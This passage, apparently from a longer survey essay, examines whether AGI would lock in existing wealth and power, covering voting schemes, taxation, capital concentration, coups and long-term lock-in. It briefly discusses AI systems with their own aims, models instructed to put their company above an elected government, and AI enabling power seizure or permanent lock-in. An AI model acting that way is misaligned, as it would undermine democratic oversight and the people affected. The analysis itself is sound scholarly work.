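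To address that last problem, Tyler John proposes, in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, an AI that responds to every person's whole set of values. He argues that a 51 percent majority would then not get everything, and that even very unusual values would have some place in the future. This aim is attractive, but such an AI would also respond to the values of people who want to hurt others.

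### When the majority is cruel

Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that his proposal might fail if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection. They might let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent beings, or exclude the other 20 percent from later decisions. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he thought he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. He would allow at most a judge who could look at the result and switch the AI off.

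The Arbital account has a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would work out what everyone would want, then what the project's contributors would want, weighting each contributor by how much they had contributed. The contributors' reflective judgment would approve or reject the first result. If it rejected that result, the AI would try again without the people who would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors' reflective judgment rejected that version too, the AI would shut down. This gives the builders a veto, even though the proposal began from the idea that they deserve no extra vote.

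In a simpler case that Cederborg describes, 51 percent of people agree on everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49 percent. An AI that always chose the option that would beat each alternative in a head-to-head vote would hurt them, however mild the preference. In ordinary politics, a narrow majority would hold back for fear of civil war, but a powerful enough AI could carry out the policy without harm to the majority.

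Yudkowsky had suggested a remedy based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Representatives of each person negotiate as if, should the talks fail, one randomly chosen person would decide everything. A majority would then have to compromise. But Cederborg found that this gives the most power to the people who want to do the most harm. Suppose 1 percent of people want everyone else to suffer, and this suffering is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If the talks failed, the other 99 percent would face a 99 percent chance of a good future (+1) and a 1 percent chance of suffering (−100). That averages −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent could demand everything in exchange for not hurting them. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023.

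The AI also could not limit itself to actions that make nobody worse off, because among billions of people every action, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off. Cederborg concludes that each person needs real influence over what the AI wants for that person, which an AI that simply follows a group cannot provide. This resembles Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea of giving people power in proportion to their stake. Such a safeguard would protect the 49 percent, but a billionaire might also use it to stop the AI from taxing him, so it would need a clear line between harming people and redistributing their wealth.

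### Counting voters who can be copied

Equal weighting also requires counting the people to be weighted, and AI could make that much harder. Goldstein and Salib, who otherwise expect democracy to work well in the far future, warn that "the easy reproduction of AI voters" could break the system. Suppose 51 people in a town of 100 oppose a measure and 49 support it. If AIs can vote, the supporters could win 52 to 51 by adding three copies of an AI that agrees with them. The opponents could then make copies of their own, and the side with more computing power would win.

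The town could divide one vote among all the copies of an AI, but someone could then train thousands of slightly different AIs and claim a vote for each. It could instead give AIs no votes, which would be unjust if some of them had interests of their own. Yudkowsky's proposal would start with the humans alive when the AI begins its work, and include anyone else only if those people's considered wishes favored it. That would stop anyone from creating extra voters, but people born later would count only as much as the original group chose.

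## Whether power held when AGI arrives would last

Unless people agree to give everyone's wishes equal weight before a very powerful AI exists, they will enter the age of AGI with whatever influence they already have. In the past, powerful people and families lost their position because they died, left heirs with other aims, depended on other people's work or faced a stronger government. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that machines as capable as humans could remove most of these limits.

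### Owning people and owning machines

Christiano began with a simple model that he knew was wrong. Next year's resources come from this year's, and whoever controls resources now controls what they produce. If everyone reinvests everything, the world gets richer but each person's share stays the same. If some people spend part of their income, their shares shrink until patient investors own nearly everything, and after that the shares hardly change. Someone who received 1 percent of the world's resources could then keep 1 percent for a very long time.

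Real fortunes don't behave like this. Christiano's explanation was that people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation or decide what it will want. But whoever makes a machine can own it and might be able to choose its goals.

| Why a 1 percent share shrinks today | What changes if machines do all the work |
|---|---|
| Children don't reliably share their parents' values | Owners give new machines the values they want |
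| Most income is wages, so 1 percent of capital earns about 0.3 percent of world income | An owner of 1 percent of the machines earns 1 percent of world income |
| Governments tax capital and redistribute the money | Machines may gain votes, and 1 percent of them would share the owner's values |
| Owners die, and their successors want other things | A machine with the owner's exact values can manage the wealth indefinitely |

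When workers save their wages, existing owners' share of the world's capital can shrink. Suppose the world's capital is worth 1,000 units and produces 200 a year, and everyone saves all their income. If 30 percent of income goes to capital, a person who owns 10 units and has no wages earns 0.6. A year later, that person has 10.6 of 1,200 units, and their share has dropped from 1 percent to 0.88 percent. If machines do all the work, the same person earns 2 and has 12 of 1,200 units, which is still 1 percent.

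Christiano concluded that the arrival of such machines might "crystallize" influence. He thought this was plausible but far from certain, and he worried that much of the influence could go to machines whose values no human shares.

The step about wages follows almost directly from the assumption that machines do all the work. The steps about values and managers require AI developers to give machines exactly the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. The step about taxes is the weakest, because it assumes that machines will vote. If only humans vote, people who own little will have more reason than ever to tax those who own the machines.

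### What taxes and saving do to the shares

Suppose ten people in a town of 100 own 75 percent of its wealth, machines do all the work, and all wealth earns 10 percent a year. The table shows the share the ten would own under different assumptions.

| | After 20 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reinvests everything | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The ten reinvest 90% of their income and the ninety reinvest half | 86% | 95% | nearly 100% |
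| Everyone reinvests everything, with a 2% yearly wealth tax shared equally | 53% | 34% | 10% |
| Unequal saving, with the same tax | 66% | 60% | 55% |

In the second row, the wealth of the ten grows by 9 percent a year and that of the ninety by 5 percent. After 20 years, the ten have 0.75 × 1.09²⁰ = 4.20 times the town's original wealth and the ninety have 0.25 × 1.05²⁰ = 0.66 times, so the ten own 86 percent of the town's wealth.

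In the third row, the ten pay 2 percent of their wealth each year and get back a tenth of the revenue, because they are a tenth of the residents. The gap between their share and 10 percent therefore shrinks by 2 percent a year, so after 50 years they have 10 + 65 × 0.98⁵⁰ = 34 percent. Each of the ten starts out 27 times as rich as each of the ninety and is less than five times as rich after 50 years. The economy's growth rate doesn't affect this result.

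A modest tax can therefore undo much inequality within a lifetime, though a 2 percent tax cannot if the rich also save much more than everyone else. Whether the inequality lasts depends mostly on who controls taxation. The ninety could easily outvote the ten, but the ten have a stronger reason to get involved. In the first year, the tax costs each of them about 0.13 percent of the town's wealth and brings each of the ninety about 0.014 percent. Mancur Olson described this imbalance in his theory of organisation.

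The example also assumes that the tax doesn't discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat the taxation of autonomous AGI systems as an optimal harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. They find that the best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. Impatient people would tax the systems more now and have less to tax later.

### Why the gap might grow

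The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution, inequality keeps growing until something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future with full automation.

They argue that capital used to need workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and wages rose, which limited the growth of fortunes. Robots can work without people, so their owners could keep adding more with little drop in returns, and nearly all income would eventually go to capital.

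Capital is much more concentrated than income. On the Gini index, where a higher number means more inequality, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public company shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would do little to help build AI or robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini index for income could stabilise at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

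They expect it to rise, because the rich save more and can buy investments that other people can't. Private companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now, and small investors mostly cannot buy shares in them. Inequality between countries could also become permanent. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines that make their cheap labour more productive, and this would no longer work if labour had little value.

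Trammell and Patel don't expect every rich person to stay rich. They think the winners would be those who start out richest, save the most, stop their heirs from spending the money and take the right amount of risk. Too much risk can shrink a fortune even when every bet is favourable. Suppose someone can repeatedly place a bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Staking a fifth of one's wealth each time makes it grow by about 2 percent per bet in the long run, while staking half makes it shrink by about 3 percent per bet. Many fortunes could therefore disappear while ownership became more concentrated, as the turnover on the *Forbes* list already suggests.

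### Whether newcomers could still rise

So far, people with little money have sometimes beaten people with a lot. The Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, built a working aeroplane before Samuel Langley, who had far more funding. Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) argues that this happens because talent is hard to buy. Talented people are rare, investors struggle to recognise them, and many of them care more about their own project than about pay. These obstacles would not apply to AI, because anyone who could afford the computing power could run copies of the best AI researcher. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies without any founders.

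Laine concludes that people without capital would have almost no way to gain influence, except perhaps in politics, where he thinks voters would still want humans. Without some deliberate change, the best outcome he foresees is a much richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" version of Norway, in which everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their position. He later wrote that readers had focused too much on personal savings. In the comments on the essay, he said his main point was the loss of human leverage, which would make powerful people need everyone else less and make their power harder to dislodge.

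One commenter replied that Roman emperors, medieval lords and late nineteenth-century industrialists all believed their power was permanent, and new technology proved them wrong. Another pointed out that even now, big companies with ten times the talent and a hundred times the capital don't reliably beat newcomers. Goldstein and Salib, who defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, make a similar argument about Rockefeller and Carnegie, whose companies no longer dominate oil and steel.

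These objections are reasonable against the idea that any one company will stay on top. They are weaker against the idea that owners as a group will stay on top, because newcomers have usually won with their own skill and labour. Rockefeller's companies lost their dominance, but he and his heirs stayed rich.

### Comfort, charity and the vote

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Laine in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January 2025. One of his reasons for doubt is that differences between generations might matter more than today's plutocrats. If the economy grew a thousandfold in the first year after AGI and the state gave everyone an income of $50,000, a person who invested half of it would have $25 million after a year. People born centuries later, when returns had fallen, might never catch up with anyone alive at the start. So inequality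 could last a long time without preserving today's ranking by wealth.

He also thinks it "pretty likely" that voters would intervene. He argues that they may tolerate billionaires while capitalism needs them, but not immortal, unemployed ones. If they taxed wealth enough to push its after-tax return below the economy's growth rate, everyone would eventually be equal. The 2 percent tax in the town is high enough to do this. The ten's wealth grows by 7.8 percent a year after tax, not counting their small share of the revenue, while the town's wealth grows by 10 percent.

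In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander (2026) is more dismissive. He thinks a few oligarchs control everything in only a "tiny shoreline" of possible futures, between human extinction and abundance for all. Even then, he expects their charity to leave everyone extremely well off, since some of them have pledged to give away part of their wealth. A commenter on Laine's essay doubted this, because generosity towards distant strangers depends on a culture that AI might change.

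Charity would also leave its recipients lucky rather than powerful, in Brian Barry's terms. People living on billionaires' gifts might be able to buy everything they wanted, but they would have no say over how anyone used the rest of the world's resources, and the gifts could stop.

### Would voters tax the owners?

Goldstein and Salib, like Alexander, expect democracies to redistribute. They argue that if AI replaced most workers, nearly all voters would want redistribution, and politicians would respond. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should be easier than it is now, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and because people tend to think that income from inherited capital is less deserved than wages.

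Evidence from existing democracies supports part of this argument. Countries that became democratic between 1960 and 2010 raised more tax. Voting machines in Brazil and the end of literacy tests in the American South moved public money towards people whose votes had begun to count. But income inequality did not reliably fall when countries became democratic, and policy in thirty European countries matched the wishes of the richest fifth slightly better than those of the poorest.

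A small advantage like this might matter little if nearly everyone lost their job at once. The studies cover societies where middle-income people have wages to protect, and many of those people agree with the rich about taxes. After AGI, people who used to earn a middle income might have interests much closer to those of the poor.

In November 2026, California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that 52 percent of voters rejected it. One opposing committee raised more than $333 million, and opponents outspent supporters ten to one. Voters also approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets. Legislators cannot override the ban, so removing it would take another ballot measure.

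According to Scripps News' *Billionaires spent big to fight California wealth tax. Voters rejected it*, about half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported the tax, while close to six in ten of those with higher incomes opposed it. The Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million to the campaign against it.

The result fits the field experiments in which campaigning changed more minds on ballot measures than in general elections, but it doesn't prove that money decided the vote. The Democratic governor, the California Teachers Association and affiliates of Planned Parenthood also opposed the tax. Washington state voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates on large incomes, both after campaigns with much less spending. Perhaps voters are more willing to tax income than wealth, or perhaps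 they approve such taxes when nobody spends hundreds of millions of dollars against them.

California's tax would have changed the distribution of wealth very little. In the town of 100, a one-time 5 percent tax on the ten, shared equally, would reduce their share of the wealth from 75 percent to about 72. Californians also voted while most of them still had work or pensions, so the vote is only a partial test of what they would do if AI took their jobs. But if a society waited until then to vote on a tax, the owners would have far more to spend on opposing it.

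Opponents also warned that billionaires would leave the state, and Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had started cutting ties with it. Trammell and Patel expect this problem to get worse. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. If it earns 100 percent a year, that takes less than a year. Robot factories could also be built in places without skilled workers, or eventually in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

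Trammell and Patel therefore think a progressive tax on capital would have to be global. Many governments would have to cooperate, including some that would gain by staying out, so even a democracy whose poorest citizens had equal influence might be unable to tax its richest ones heavily.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Democracies would also have to stay democratic. Laine argues that since the industrial revolution, the interests of states and ordinary people have been unusually well aligned. A strong state needed educated workers, consumers and soldiers, and workers could strike. If machines did this work, the state would need its citizens' goodwill much less.

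Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this argument to economies, cultures and governments. They think people could lose control over all three without a coup or an AI rebellion, if each comes to depend less on human participation. Taxing AI companies might keep everyone fed, but in their view governments that rely on such taxes "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

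If AI replaces workers, governments could come to resemble rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the output of AI models, therefore argues that governments should pass the tax before AI replaces workers, while they still have a reason to care what citizens want. But a government that lost that reason could later spend the revenue on something else.

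Goldstein and Salib think the comparison fails. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose theory of the rentier state covers only rents that a small part of the population collects from abroad. In a Gulf oil state, the government owns the oil and needs few citizens to sell it. If citizens owned the AIs, a government that taxed them would still depend on those citizens, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. They also point to Norway, which has a lot of oil and a responsive government.

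The reply shows that revenue from machines doesn't have to make a government indifferent. But in the town of 100, the people who could shut down production are mainly the ten who own 75 percent of it. This would increase their influence in the way Charles Lindblom described. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership. After 50 years of the 2 percent tax, the ninety would own two-thirds of the town's wealth, but only if they had enough influence to pass the tax and keep it for that long.

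Norway's example gives some support to both sides. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, so it is good evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most Norwegians still work and the state still needs them for much of its revenue and for its army.

Goldstein and Salib also question whether human work would lose its value. Suppose an hour of computing can either earn $500 in research or do five hours' worth of human gardening. As long as computing is scarce, a gardener can charge up to $100 an hour, because replacing each hour of the gardener's work would mean losing $100 of research. People would then keep their wages and some bargaining power, even though machines were better at everything. The wage would fall if computing became plentiful and there was less valuable work for it to do. It could also fall below what people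 need to live on if machines competed with them for scarce resources such as land or energy.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Goldstein and Salib's confidence rests mainly on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in 2003. The selectorate is everyone who has a role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. A democracy with universal suffrage has a large selectorate and a winning coalition of about half of it, while an autocracy may have a winning coalition of a few generals and officials.

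Suppose the town's leader has 100 units to spend and can either build a clinic worth 3 units to each resident or hand out the money to supporters. If the leader needs 51 supporters, each would get less than 2 units, so they would all prefer the clinic. If the leader needs only five, each can get 20 units, and the town won't get a clinic. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change this calculation for leaders who still have to win elections.

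The calculation may well stay the same, but AI could change how many supporters a ruler needs. Dictators have always depended on people to run their armies, police and tax offices, and those people could refuse an order or demand something in return. In an interview about their paper, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that loyal AI officials and soldiers could remove the need for a human winning coalition, which would make autocracy more competitive. In that case, selectorate theory predicts that rulers would do less for the public, so the theory supports the pessimists as much as the optimists.

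The theory also makes democracies look rather better than they are, because it counts votes and leaves out campaign money, lobbying and control of the agenda. If leaders need donors as well as voters to win, the real winning coalition is smaller, or at least some of its members are much harder to replace.

### Taking power by force

A small group might also use AI to seize power. A coup today usually needs many soldiers and officials to take part or stand aside, and they often don't. Laine notes that an army of machines could need the agreement of far fewer people. He adds that programmers could build limits on the army's use into the machines, and that these limits might be harder to ignore than a law or a social norm. He is therefore unsure whether coups would become easier overall.

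One theory holds that elites gave people the vote because they feared revolution. If machines could put down any revolt, that fear would disappear, and elites would have less reason to leave democratic institutions alone. Trammell and Patel accept that a robot army could make revolutions much easier to suppress, but argue that people can have power through their ability to cause destruction, even if nobody needs their work. Goldstein and Salib likewise suggest that new weapons might give leaders more reason to fear ordinary citizens. That fear might make a government listen, but it could equally give it a reason to watch everyone closely and take away their remaining freedoms. Power based on the ability to cause destruction would also give the most influence to the people most willing to cause harm.

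Goldstein and Salib also suggest that the machines might have aims of their own, so a ruler would have to bargain with them too. This could limit a dictator, though it wouldn't necessarily help the rest of the population.

A seizure of power would also make calculations about wealth irrelevant. The ten own 75 percent of the town only as long as someone enforces their property rights. *On Owning Galaxies*, a reply to people who expect AI company shares to buy them planets, objects to the assumption that property rights would survive a period of extremely rapid AI progress. If they don't survive, power would depend mainly on whose orders the most capable AIs follow. Alexander suggests that governments check how companies instruct their models to handle a conflict between the company and the elected government. If a model is instructed to put the company first, a vote to tax the company might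 be hard to enforce.

### Lock-in and the dominant institution

Taxes, elections and revolts have usually undone concentrations of power within a few generations or centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it technologically possible to keep one set of goals in force for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They claim only that such lock-in is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

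Their argument starts with how an institution could preserve its goals. Religions and constitutions change partly because later generations reinterpret old words. An institution could instead store copies of AI systems that understand its goals, and consult them when something unexpected happens. Digital error correction can keep such copies intact for an extremely long time, and storing them in many places would protect them from local disasters.

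The institution would then have to keep following those goals. It could give all its work to AIs, reset them often, and have several copies vote on each important decision. If each of three copies independently had a 1 percent chance of having drifted from the original goals, the chance that at least two had drifted would be about 0.03 percent. Voting works only if the copies drift for unrelated reasons. It would not help if one new philosophical argument could persuade all of them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very cautious institution could stop its AIs from considering such arguments at all, though they hope few would do so.

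Finally, others might be unable to stop it. Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. It could build enough loyal AIs to outnumber everyone else, and watch people closely enough to stop them from developing weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. It would then no longer face the threats that ended past regimes, such as foreign invasion, rebellion and the deaths of leaders. There would also be no stronger outside government like the one that ended southern literacy tests.

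Goldstein and Salib object that the argument depends mostly on the assumption of a dominant institution. No organisation has ever been dominant in this sense, and they see no obvious path from AGI to one if AGI arrives in liberal democracies. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance. Finnveden and colleagues mention that most of the world's economic and military powers could agree to create the institution. Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups with different values would accept something so permanent when contracts, elections and laws already let them make shorter commitments.

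This is a good argument against expecting a peaceful worldwide agreement on permanent goals, especially because countries have found much smaller agreements difficult, but it is a weaker argument against one country or company pulling ahead. Trammell and Patel expect that, once growth comes from capital rather than workers, the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's economy. If it grows by 3 percent a year and the rest of the world by 2 percent, it needs about 113 years to match everyone else combined. If it grows by 100 percent a year and the rest by 50 percent, it needs less than four years. Elections inside that country might stop one party from controlling it forever, but they would not protect foreigners, who cannot vote in them.

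Power may stay fixed for a long time without a dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues think that values might stabilise without much effort if people stopped dying, no major technologies remained to be invented, and AI could serve any goal equally well. Under those conditions, several countries or companies could each keep their position. Whether this lasted a hundred years or a million would matter very little to someone with little influence when AGI arrives.

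The same technology could also protect democracy. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that preserves goals such as having people make future decisions democratically, and they suggest that liberal democracy might need some such stability to survive in the long run. But guaranteeing everyone one vote forever wouldn't give them equal influence. If the rules also banned wealth taxes forever, the ten could keep their 75 percent of the town through any number of free elections.
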